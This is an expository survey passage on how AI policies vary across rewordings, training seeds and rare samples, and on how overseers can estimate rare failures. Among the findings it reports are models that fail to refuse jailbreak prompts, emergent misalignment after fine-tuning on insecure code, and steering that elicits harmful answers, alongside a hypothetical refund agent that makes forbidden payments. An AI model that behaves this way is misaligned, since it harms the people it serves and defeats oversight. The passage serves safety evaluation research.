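When a decision changes with the wording of a request, the change may be arbitrary, or it may systematically favour people who write in a certain way. Priest separates these possibilities using complaints from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's public database. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, instructed to preserve every fact, each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, one for each combination of two ages, three types of place, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status.

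Three systems then chose among no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each gave a single answer for their own rewrites. The third, Jev, gave a probability for each remedy. The main test used 72,000 rewrites of 1,000 complaints that Priest had set aside.

Repeating each part of the process separately showed how much variation that part produced. The table gives the average total variation distance between two sets of Jev's probabilities.

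| What changed | Distance |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same text scored twice) | 0.021 |
| Order of the three options reversed | 0.058 |
| Rewriting model, same persona | 0.091 |
| Rewriting model and persona | 0.092 |

Changing the persona as well as the rewriting model added almost no variation. After seeing the main results, Priest designed a further analysis that broke down by source the variation in Jev's monetary probability across versions of the same complaint. Persona effects that appeared with both rewriting models accounted for 1.6%, consistent differences between the two models for 47%, and option order and scoring noise for 12%. The remaining 39% was mostly paraphrase but could include persona effects that appeared with only one of the models.

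Complaints written in older, college-educated or higher-status styles still systematically received slightly more generous remedies. In the main test, the largest difference in how often two groups received money was 0.47 percentage points, between education groups with GPT-4o-mini.

Individual decisions varied more than the group averages. GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money on two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 6.3% of the time. Jev did so 2.6% to 3.3% of the time, with its threshold set so that it awarded money as often as each GPT model. These figures can be larger than the group differences because changes in opposite directions cancel in an average. If 100 complaints are reworded and two people lose a payment while two others gain one, the group difference is zero even though four decisions have changed.

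GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate of 3.8% is low partly because it awarded money in only 8.6% of cases. In half of the disagreements, the first version of a complaint receives money and the second doesn't, which is 1.9% of all pairs. So when one version receives money, another doesn't about 22% of the time (1.9 divided by 8.6). For GPT-5-mini, the figure is about 28%. The outcome consistency formula that Rabanser and colleagues used would still give GPT-4o-mini's monetary decisions a score above 0.92, because most complaints receive no money in any version.

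Changing the facts did change the remedy in the expected direction, whether the edit added a documented bank error with a financial loss or recast the problem as the customer's mistake. The difference in remedy between these two edits was 49 to 387 times the largest persona gap in the same system. An overseer would want this variation, but a test that rewarded unchanging decisions would penalise it.

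Some rewrites also changed facts by accident. Two other language models checked a sample, and one flagged material changes in 3.3% of rewrites and the other in 11.7%. They agreed poorly on which rewrites contained such changes. When Priest excluded every rewrite that either model had flagged, or whose dollar amounts didn't match, GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate in the sample fell only from 5.0% to 4.7%. Undetected changes and ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the remaining disagreement. The study had no correct answers to compare with, and some complaints may have had more than one defensible remedy. The personas were a language model's imitation of how groups write, so real customers' styles could have larger or smaller effects.

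Priest then tried to reduce both problems by rewriting complaints in one plain, polite style before the decision. On 500 complaints, this cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its status gap by 87%, although a repeat on 100 complaints was too imprecise to confirm the reductions. Rewriting reversed Jev's age and education gaps. It did not make individual decisions clearly more stable for either system, perhaps because the standardised text is another paraphrase.

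Averaging decisions over three standard styles reduced the variation in GPT-4o-mini's remedy scores by 18%. A majority vote over the same three styles lowered its rate of disagreement about money only from 4.1% to 3.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Averaging Jev's probabilities over all six orders of the options also made little difference, changing its disagreement rate from 3.3% to 3.2%.

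## Differences between policies trained with different seeds

Repeated runs and reworded prompts reveal variation within one trained policy, but not which other policies the same training could have produced. Suppose a company trains the refund agent once, and it refunds every order with a cracked lid, however often an overseer repeats or rewords the complaint. Its measured variation is zero, but a second training run on the same data with a different seed might produce an agent that declines every time. Comparing policies across seeds measures how much behaviour the training recipe leaves undetermined.

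### Variation within and between training runs

Suppose a developer trains *n* policies, π₁ to π*ₙ*, and pools them by choosing one at random and letting it act. In a given state, the entropy of the pooled policy π̄ splits in the same way as pooled entropy across prompts, with the seed in place of the prompt:

$$H(\bar\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(\pi_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\bar\pi)$$

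The first part is the average entropy within a policy. The second is the average KL divergence of the policies from the pool, which equals the information the seed carries about the action. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) applies the same formula to language models' next-token predictions.

| Five training runs | Pooled entropy (nats) | Within runs | Between runs |
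|---|---|---|---|
| Three always refund, two always decline | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Each refunds 60% of the time and otherwise declines | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Four always refund within the limit, one always overpays | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

If three runs always refund and two always decline, each refunding policy diverges from the pool by ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, and each declining policy by ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats. The average is 0.67 nats. Observing one of these agents once is enough to predict its next decision on the same complaint. If every policy instead refunds 60% of the time, the pooled records look the same, but an agent's next decision remains uncertain however many times it is observed. The group that includes an agent that always overpays has the lowest pooled entropy of the three groups.

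A few seeds usually give too low an estimate of the variation between runs. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the estimate by *n*/(*n* − 1), which works when policies differ slightly but fails when they disagree outright. For the three runs that refund and the two that decline, the correction would raise the estimate from 0.67 to 0.84 nats, above the maximum of 0.69 for two actions.

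Agreement between seeds, like consistency across repeated runs, doesn't show that the behaviour is right. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that measuring disagreement between models can't reveal errors they all share.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On an ordinary test set, accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average.

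The models differed far more on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, although the words are the same. On such swaps, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. McCoy and colleagues think this is probably because training can settle on many solutions that fit the data about equally well. The runs were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories of test sentence, so the training recipe left only some behaviour open.

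*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later evidence that these differences were systematic. Juneja and colleagues grouped the 100 models by whether a path of low training loss connected their weights. The groups matched the division between models that used sentence structure and those that relied on shared words.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training pipeline is underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish underspecification, which makes identically trained models fail in different ways, from a flaw in the data that every retrained model would learn. For instance, if photographs of cancerous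 skin often contain a surgeon's ink marks, any model that maximises test accuracy will use the marks.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for differences between retrained models using "stress tests" of behaviour that ordinary testing doesn't cover. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50, changing only the seed. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was at best a weak guide to its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

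Copies with similar scores also disagreed about individual images. Two copies disagreed on the labels for 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of photographs showing familiar objects in varied settings. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera not represented in their training data than on the standard test set.

Some apparent differences between seeds come from the limited number of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points over the whole distribution the test examples came from. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Most of the smaller model's variation therefore came from which examples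 happened to be in the test set, while most of the larger model's came from real differences between runs.

### Refusals and misalignment across seeds

Few studies retrain large language models to compare their safety, because each training run is expensive. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 models of about a billion parameters. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then gave each one the same safety training under two further seeds. Each of the 150 final models responded 20 times to each of 3,212 prompts that try to get around safety training.

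For each pair of models, Chang and colleagues correlated how often the two failed to refuse each prompt, after correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data, but not the run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining run therefore made much more difference than also changing the data. But a correlation compares the pattern across prompts, and two models can have the same pattern even if one refuses less often overall. The data mattered more for the overall refusal rate, accounting for an estimated 49% of its variance, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the safety-training seed. These estimates had large uncertainty.

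The automatic judge missed many refusals, and an audit lowered the average non-refusal rate from 0.528 to 0.278. Under human labels for four of the models, those from the same pretraining run still agreed more closely, so the judge's errors do not explain the whole pattern. The safety-training seed changed only the order of the examples. Other changes at that stage could have larger effects, since models with the same pretrained weights diverged widely during fine-tuning in the BERT experiment.

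Larger models may disagree less. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement between separately trained models fell roughly as *N*<sup>−γ</sup>, where *N* is the number of parameters and γ was between 0.08 and 0.20. At that rate, models with ten times as many parameters would disagree only 17% to 37% less. This result concerns next-token predictions and may not hold for refusals.

Fine-tuning seeds can change the measured harm even when the direction of the effect is stable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuning increased harmfulness in every case it tested. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model trained with the same data and settings scored 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

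Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model's answers harmful on unrelated subjects. They trained 12 open models on insecure code, using two seeds, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. A result that is significant for one seed and not the other doesn't prove that the seeds differ. For example, the effect for Llama-3.1-70B on a 10-point scale was 0.99 with one seed and 2.06 with the other. Both effects were towards greater misalignment, though only the larger was significant.

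The timing of misalignment also varied. The last checkpoint of Qwen3-235B without significant misalignment came at step 24 of 40 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. A developer who used the first run to decide when to stop training would have stopped the second too late.

Other evidence suggests that the training recipe may determine some of this behaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning task, looking for runs that learned the task equally well but stayed better aligned in general. It found no strong examples, but it didn't try many seeds, so it doesn't rule out such runs.

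### Training separate runs to behave alike

Variation between seeds is also something a developer can try to reduce. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make similar behaviour across training runs an explicit goal alongside high reward. They define the behavioural consistency of a training algorithm as

$$\mathcal{V} = \mathbb{E}_{i,j}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\big[D\big(\pi_i(\cdot|s),\,\pi_j(\cdot|s)\big)\big]$$

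Here *i* and *j* are independent training runs, *D* is a divergence such as KL, and μ is the average distribution of states that the algorithm's own policies visit. Lower values mean more similar policies. An algorithm that always returned the same useless policy would score zero, so Hussing and colleagues pair the measure with reward. Because μ depends on the algorithm, the measure may compare policies in different states for different algorithms.

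Their method starts from action values. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the return an agent expects after taking action *a* in state *s*. A Boltzmann policy turns these values into probabilities proportional to exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/α), where α is a temperature like the one in a language model's decoder. Let Δ be the largest difference between two runs' values for any action in a state. If both runs use a temperature of at least Δ/κ there, for a chosen constant κ, then

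$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_2) \leq 2\kappa$$

In the proof, the log ratio of the two probabilities is the sum of two terms. The first is the difference between the action's two values, divided by α, which is at most Δ/α. The second is the log ratio of the sums that make each policy's probabilities add up to 1. It is also at most Δ/α, because each term in one sum is at most exp(Δ/α) times its counterpart in the other. The log ratio of the two probabilities is therefore at most 2Δ/α, which is at most 2κ.

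Differences between seeds can make two measures of latitude disagree. For example, suppose one run gives two actions the values 1 and 0, and another run gives them 0 and 1.

| Temperature | Probability of each run's preferred action | Entropy of each policy (nats) | KL between policies | Information carried by the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 10.0 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

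Raising the temperature makes each policy far less predictable and the two policies far more alike. The pooled entropy stays at 0.69 nats, so variation between the runs has only been replaced by variation within them. At a temperature of 2, the theorem's bound on the divergence is 1 nat, well above the actual value of 0.12.

Suppose two agents trained with different seeds can either escalate a complaint or make a forbidden refund. At a temperature of 0.1, the first almost always escalates and the second almost always makes the refund, so a few tests would show the employer which one to deploy. At a temperature of 2, the first makes the refund in 38% of cases and the second in 62%. Their behaviour is now much more similar, but neither is safe to deploy.

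Hussing and colleagues raise the temperature only where value estimates disagree, instead of keeping it permanently high. Estimates from other runs aren't available during training, so their method, Q-value Expectile Disagreement (QED), uses the disagreement between two value networks within the same run. It samples eight actions from the policy, averages the differences between the networks' estimates with extra weight on the large ones, and sets the temperature in proportion to that average. As the differences shrink, the temperature falls towards the level used in ordinary training. Across tasks, early disagreement within a run correlated strongly with disagreement between runs (*R*² = 0.77).

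Hussing and colleagues added QED to two existing algorithms and tested them on 18 simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a two-legged body run, with ten seeds per task. SAC-LN learns from recorded experience, and MAD-SAC also learns from experience generated by a model of the environment. QED reduced the divergence between runs by about two orders of magnitude in both, with little loss of reward at well-chosen settings. The strictest settings reduced MAD-SAC's reward by about 5% and SAC-LN's by more than 10%, and slowed learning.

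Rewards also became more similar across seeds, but only with MAD-SAC, where the confidence interval around average performance narrowed by up to 50%. With SAC-LN, some runs became unstable and failed. A higher temperature makes a policy try actions that its data barely covers, and a value network can badly overestimate the value of these actions.

Hussing and colleagues also compared the policies' actions step by step, to check that the policies weren't alike merely because they had become more random. The actions were closer too. In a running task, ordinary training produced one policy that began with a small hop, one that walked and one that built up to a larger jump. With QED, all three began with the same wide jump. But divergence often remained above 1 nat in tasks with more complex bodies. None of the tasks measured safety, and Hussing and colleagues leave open when a developer should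 preserve different ways of solving a task.

### When seed differences matter for one deployed model

The most direct evidence about a deployed model is a test of the model itself, because its customers aren't affected by what policies trained with other seeds would have done. Retraining with different seeds can still help an overseer choose the tests. If five versions of the refund agent score equally well on ordinary complaints but disagree about complaints in a foreign currency, the employer can't infer from the ordinary score how a version handles foreign currency, and has to test that separately. D'Amour and colleagues similarly recommend explicit tests of any required behaviour that ordinary evaluation doesn't guarantee.

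Seed variance matters more when a company trains a replacement model from scratch. Chang and colleagues looked at prompts on which at least 90% of a model's responses failed to refuse. A second model from the same pretraining run reached that failure rate on 75.0% of these prompts, compared with 60.9% for a model from another run on the same data and 58.7% for a model trained on different data. The researchers conclude that a new pretraining run may need its own adversarial testing, even if the data and safety training are unchanged.

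Reusing the original seed doesn't guarantee the same policy. When Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run with its original seed, the average correlation between models from separate runs was 0.844. That is much closer to the 0.814 for runs with different seeds than to the 0.985 for models from the same run. Small numerical differences on the processors were enough to make training produce a different model. A company that wants to use the exact policy it tested therefore has to save the weights.

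Testing several seeds gives evidence about the training recipe, but a handful can easily miss an occasional bad outcome. If one training run in five produces an agent that overpays, five independent runs will all look safe about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Even with a perfect test, five clean runs rule out only recipes that fail in more than about 45% of runs, at 95% confidence.

An update that continues from the deployed weights inherits most of the model's history. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the effect of shared history by splitting the training of small text-prediction models at different points and giving each branch the remaining data in a different order. Compared with independent runs, the share of disagreement lost was roughly

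$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

where *b*/*T* is the fraction of training that the branches had in common. Branches that split halfway lost about 63% of the disagreement. The formula can't hold to the very end, where it gives 86% although identical models would lose all of it. When they trained only a small set of added weights after a late split, a common and cheap form of fine-tuning, disagreement fell by a further factor of two to four.

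Shared training history makes an old safety test more likely to still apply, but doesn't guarantee it. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) gave identical further training to branches of one model that differed only in a final stretch of pretraining. According to Chang and colleagues' summary, the branches had similar refusal behaviour after fine-tuning on example answers, but differed after the rest of the training. A test run before an update can therefore miss a difference that only the update brings out.

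Random variation in an update can also look like an effect of new data. If one version of an update scores 0.82 for harmfulness and a revised version scores 0.73, the revision may have helped, but the small Llama model showed the same gap when only the seed changed. If a recipe varies that much, a developer would have to repeat both versions with several seeds before concluding that the revision helped. The score of 0.73 would still describe that particular model, within the limits of the test.

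## Coverage of the action space and rare actions

Coverage is how much of a set of possible actions, states or trajectories a policy reaches, however rarely. It therefore counts a rare bad action, to which entropy gives little weight. Running only a few tests may not reveal such an action, or an occasional bad policy if those tests come from only a few training runs.

### From a count to an effective number

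The simplest measure of coverage is the size of a policy's support, which is the set of actions it gives a probability above zero. Policies A and C of the refund agent each have three actions in their support, but A's third action is escalation and C's is the forbidden refund.

A count gives an action taken in 1% of cases the same weight as one taken in 98%. An effective number is the number of equally likely actions that would be just as varied. Ecologists, who face the same problem when they count species, use a family of effective numbers called Hill numbers:

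$$D_q = \Big(\sum_a \pi(a|s)^q\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The sum covers the actions in the support, and the order *q* sets how strongly common actions dominate. At order 0, every action adds 1, so the Hill number is the number of actions in the support. As *q* approaches 1, the Hill number approaches the exponential of the entropy. At order 2, the sum is the probability that two independent runs take the same action, and the Hill number is 1 divided by that probability.

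For policy C, the sum at order 2 is 0.98² + 0.01² + 0.01², or 0.9606, which gives an effective number of 1.04. Policy A's three actions are equally likely, so its effective number is 3 at every order.

| Policy | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Cases with a forbidden refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4 | 2.91 | 2.66 | 1% |
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| C | 3 | 1.12 | 1.04 | 1% |
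| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

At order 2, policy C looks almost the same as D, because the forbidden refund contributes only 0.0001 to the sum. The higher orders measure how varied the agent's typical behaviour is, and they are barely affected by the action the employer most needs to know about. Order 0 counts that action but doesn't identify it, so the employer would learn more from a list of the actions than from any of these numbers.

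Order 0 is also the hardest to measure. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every token some probability, so its support contains every possible text, including any that triggers a forbidden payment. An overseer therefore has to choose a probability threshold, such as one case in a million. The observed count of different actions also grows with the number of test runs. For Policy C, it averages 1.8 in 50 runs and 2.9 in 300.

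### Coverage of large spaces

Counting the different actions a policy takes works when it has only four to choose from, but a robot can reach countless positions and a language model can write countless texts. Measuring variety in such large spaces requires a rule for when two behaviours count as alike, and the choice of rule can make a policy look more or less varied than it is.

Fraschini and colleagues measure the entropy of a policy's occupancy over states, counting every step of an episode equally. If the state is the room a robot is in, a robot that turns left or right at random without leaving its room has an action entropy of 0.69 nats and an occupancy entropy of zero. A robot that drives a fixed route through ten rooms, spending equal time in each, has an action entropy of zero and an occupancy entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, which corresponds to an effective number of ten rooms.

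The definition of a state determines which situations count as the same. If the state also included the time, the robot that never leaves its room would visit a new state at every step, and its occupancy entropy over ten steps would rise to 2.30 nats as well.

Fraschini and colleagues use occupancy to select a varied set of policies. They pool the occupancies of many randomly generated policies and score each policy by its contribution to the pool's entropy, which is its own occupancy entropy plus its KL divergence from the pool. They report that selecting the highest-scoring policies preserved rare, high-performing behaviour that selection by actions often discarded. A policy scores high if it ranges widely or goes where the others don't, and such behaviour may be useful or dangerous.

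The Vendi score extends the effective number to things that are partly alike. It starts with *n* sampled outputs and a table *K* of the similarity between every pair, where 1 means identical and 0 means entirely different. If λ₁ to λ*ₙ* are the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*, the score is

$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The eigenvalues add up to 1 and serve as probabilities, so the similarity function must never produce negative ones. The score is 1 if all the outputs are identical and *n* if no two have anything in common. The four example runs of the refund agent score 4 if only identical texts count as similar, 2 if runs with the same action do, and 1 if runs with the same payment do.

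Partial similarity can make the score too low or too high. Suppose half of an agent's payment instructions are for $50 and half are for a forbidden $80, and a text comparison rates the two as 0.9 similar. The eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, and the score is 1.22. Eight phrasings of a single approval, with a similarity of 0.2 between any two, would score 7.2.

The same formula measures variety among trajectories once the observer defines how similar two runs are. The two earlier runs shared 19 steps, then one ended in a refund and the other in a refusal. If similarity is the share of matching steps, theirs is 0.95, which gives a score of 1.12. Comparing only the final actions gives a similarity of 0 and a score of 2.

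For tasks with checkable answers, researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Its average over many tasks measures how many of them the policy can solve at all. Suppose one model always solves 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, and another solves each task in 5% of attempts. The first model scores 60% at any *k*, while the second scores 5% with one attempt and 99.4% with a hundred.

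Here the program that checks the answers treats all correct answers as alike, so a model that can produce only one solution to each task scores as well as a model that can produce twenty. An overseer can also apply the formula to harmful acts instead of correct answers. For example, Policy C makes a forbidden refund in 1% of cases, so it has a 63% chance of making at least one over a hundred cases.

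### Safe actions that remain open

The number of actions a policy uses doesn't show how many others it could safely take. Policy D always refunds within the limit, but it could also decline or escalate without breaking a rule. A driver on a narrow cliff road may also use a single steering angle, but any other angle would be fatal.

In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) study this margin in reinforcement learning. They begin with a set of failure states. A state is viable if some policy could avoid failure from there forever, and an action is viable if it keeps the system in viable states. A car too close to a wall to stop is no longer in a viable state, even though it has not crashed yet.

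In a state with *k* viable actions, a safe policy's entropy is at most ln *k*. Beside a cliff where one of four moves is fatal, this limit falls from 1.39 nats to 1.10. Massiani and colleagues therefore use a safe policy's cumulative entropy as a measure of the viable actions it keeps open over the long term:

$$\bar S(x,\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, H\big(\pi(\cdot|X_t)\big)\Big]$$

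Here *x* is the starting state, *X*ₜ is the state at step *t* and γ is the discount. They define one safe policy as at least as robust as another if its cumulative entropy is at least as high from every viable state.

Massiani and colleagues give a counterexample to the simpler approach of summing the logarithm of the number of viable actions in each visited state. Two policies leave the same starting state by different routes, and a disturbance could push either into a state with few options. One route offers more chances to avoid or delay that outcome. The sum gives both policies the same score because, on the riskier route, it counts the action that leads into the restrictive state as one more option. Cumulative entropy counts an action only if the policy sometimes takes it, and then also includes the narrower choices that follow.

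This feature also limits what an overseer can learn from the measure. Policy D has a cumulative entropy of zero, but so would a policy with only one safe action in every state, so an overseer can't tell from a low value whether the policy ignored other safe actions or had none. A high value is reassuring only if the policy is already known to be safe, because forbidden actions also add entropy.

Massiani and colleagues trained policies to maximise reward plus α times the cumulative entropy, with a penalty for failure. They tested each policy by taking its most likely action in every state. In a grid world with a cliff beside the shortest route, a higher α moved the most likely path further from the edge and made it longer.

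Two simulated control tasks tested whether this distance helped when random disturbances, absent during training, changed the actions. In the first, a pendulum earned more reward for leaning towards 40° but failed if it reached 90°. Its controls ranged from −2 to 2, and the disturbances were as large as 1. Policies trained with an α of 0.1 avoided failure in 16% of episodes, while those trained with an α of 0.5 avoided it in practically all.

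The second task used a one-legged hopping robot with controls from −1 to 1. With disturbances of up to 0.5, the success rate was 31% at α = 0.1 and 92% at α = 0.8. Results varied widely among the 25 training seeds, and at high values of α some robots avoided failure by standing still instead of doing the task.

Entropy improved safety only when the penalty was large enough. The trained policies gave every action some probability, including fatal ones. When the penalty was fixed, raising α eventually made fatal actions more likely. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty can reduce the probability of each fatal action below any chosen level. They support the link between cumulative entropy and resistance to disturbances with experiments and leave a formal account to future work.

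The policies in the two control tasks were also deterministic when tested, because each always took its most likely action. Their entropy during testing therefore did not indicate which ones could withstand disturbances. That ability depended on the entropy of the random version of each policy used in training.

### Actions that never appear in testing

An overseer who has never seen a forbidden refund can still put a limit on how common it is. If an action has probability *p*, the chance that it never appears in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound, at 95% confidence, of roughly

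$$p \leq \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Observing 300 runs without the action rules out a rate above about 1% at 95% confidence. Equivalently, an overseer needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing an action that occurs in 1% of runs, and about three million for one that occurs once in a million runs.

These figures assume that the runs are independent and resemble the cases the agent will face in use. Suppose the refund agent always overpays on 1% of complaints and never on the others. If the employer tests ten complaints 30 times each, it has 300 runs but only a 9.6% chance of including a complaint that triggers the overpayment. Testing 300 different complaints once each would raise that chance to 95%.

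The 3/*n* bound applies to an action, or a class of actions, that the overseer has named in advance. The Good–Turing estimate addresses actions that nobody has thought of. If *N*₁ is the number of different actions seen exactly once in *n* runs, the total probability of all the actions not yet seen is about

$$\frac{N_1}{n}$$

The share of runs whose action occurs exactly once in the record estimates how often a further run would produce a new action. This is because, if we remove one run from the record, its action is missing from the remaining runs only if it occurred exactly once. For example, if an agent produces 12 sequences of tool calls exactly once each in 200 runs, the next run has about a 6% chance of producing an unseen sequence.

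The estimate is unreliable when only a few actions are possible. Fifty runs of policy C will quite often contain only permitted refunds. In that case no action has occurred exactly once, so the estimate is zero, even though the two unseen actions have a combined probability of 2%. The 3/*n* bound gives 6%, which better reflects the uncertainty that remains after 50 runs.

The estimate also depends on how the observer groups behaviour. If every difference in wording counts as a new action, almost every long message is unique and the estimated probability of unseen actions is close to 1. Grouping messages by the payment they trigger may reduce the estimate to nearly 0.

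### Estimating rates too low to observe

Very rare actions can occur regularly in a system that handles millions of requests. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring per request, a system that handles a million requests a day will take it once a day on average, and at least once on 63% of days.

Safety tests often sample one answer per request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compares this practice with repeated sampling. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them, without adding text meant to bypass that training.

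| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when always choosing the likeliest token | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged the answers, and its mistakes matter more as the number of samples grows. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model under test always refused. The percentages in the last column are therefore less certain than the general finding that sampling a single answer can miss rare harmful ones.

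Ten thousand samples per request are too many for routine use, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which samples from a modified model that misbehaves more often and then corrects for the modification. Suppose the refund agent overpays once in 10,000 cases and a modified version overpays half the time. In 500 runs, the modified version would overpay about 250 times. Each overpayment gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 250 × 0.0002/500, or 0.0001, which matches the unmodified agent's rate. With 500 runs of the unmodified agent, the employer would have a 95% chance of seeing no overpayments.

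Angell and colleagues created the modified model by adding a vector to the original's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, 10,000 samples are a weak check on the rarest events. For example, ten harmful answers in 10,000 are consistent with any rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

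Because the estimates needed less computation, it was also practical to test how rewording affects rare behaviour. A language model rewrote each request in 25 ways that kept its meaning and weren't designed to defeat the safety training. For a request about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. An estimate for one wording can therefore be very inaccurate for another wording of the same request.

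The method requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering. Angell and colleagues outline a way to extend the method to longer conversations but did not test it.

Little work had addressed how to estimate such small probabilities for language models before *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). The paper studies the chance that a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice. The models had only one to four layers, so Wu and Hilton could run more than four billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model calls, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these events even once.

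Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling over inputs with methods that fit a probability distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and extrapolate to rare values. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat plain sampling. However, importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the rare output, so it can fail when these are hard to find. Wu and Hilton also note that a single token is an unrealistic target, since the behaviour that worries developers usually involves long texts or a series of actions.

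Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same test and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs, which an overseer could easily mistake for evidence of safety. Their own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as a one-in-a-million probability is the product of six one-in-ten probabilities. It was generally more accurate than the best extrapolation method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The extrapolation method did better when underestimates counted for much more, because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that auditors checking for catastrophic risks may reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

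All of these methods estimate the probability of an event that someone has already described. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this task from exploring what a model's rare events look like, and describes the whole field as "still in its infancy".

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of queries to predict how a model will behave across a much larger set. The method starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows a specified behaviour. Two queries may both produce refusals in testing even though one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing dangerous instructions and the other has a one-in-a-billion chance. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries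 with the highest probabilities.

The forecast extrapolates the upper end of this distribution. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ should be close to a straight line for high scores:

$$\log \Pr(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

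They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Suppose the most dangerous 1% of queries have a probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least 10⁻³. The exponent's magnitude falls from 4 to 3, and the straight line implies that it is multiplied by the same 3/4 for every further tenfold increase in rarity. The line therefore predicts a threshold of 10⁻²·²⁵, or 0.6%, for the most dangerous query in 10,000, and about 2% for the most dangerous in 100,000.

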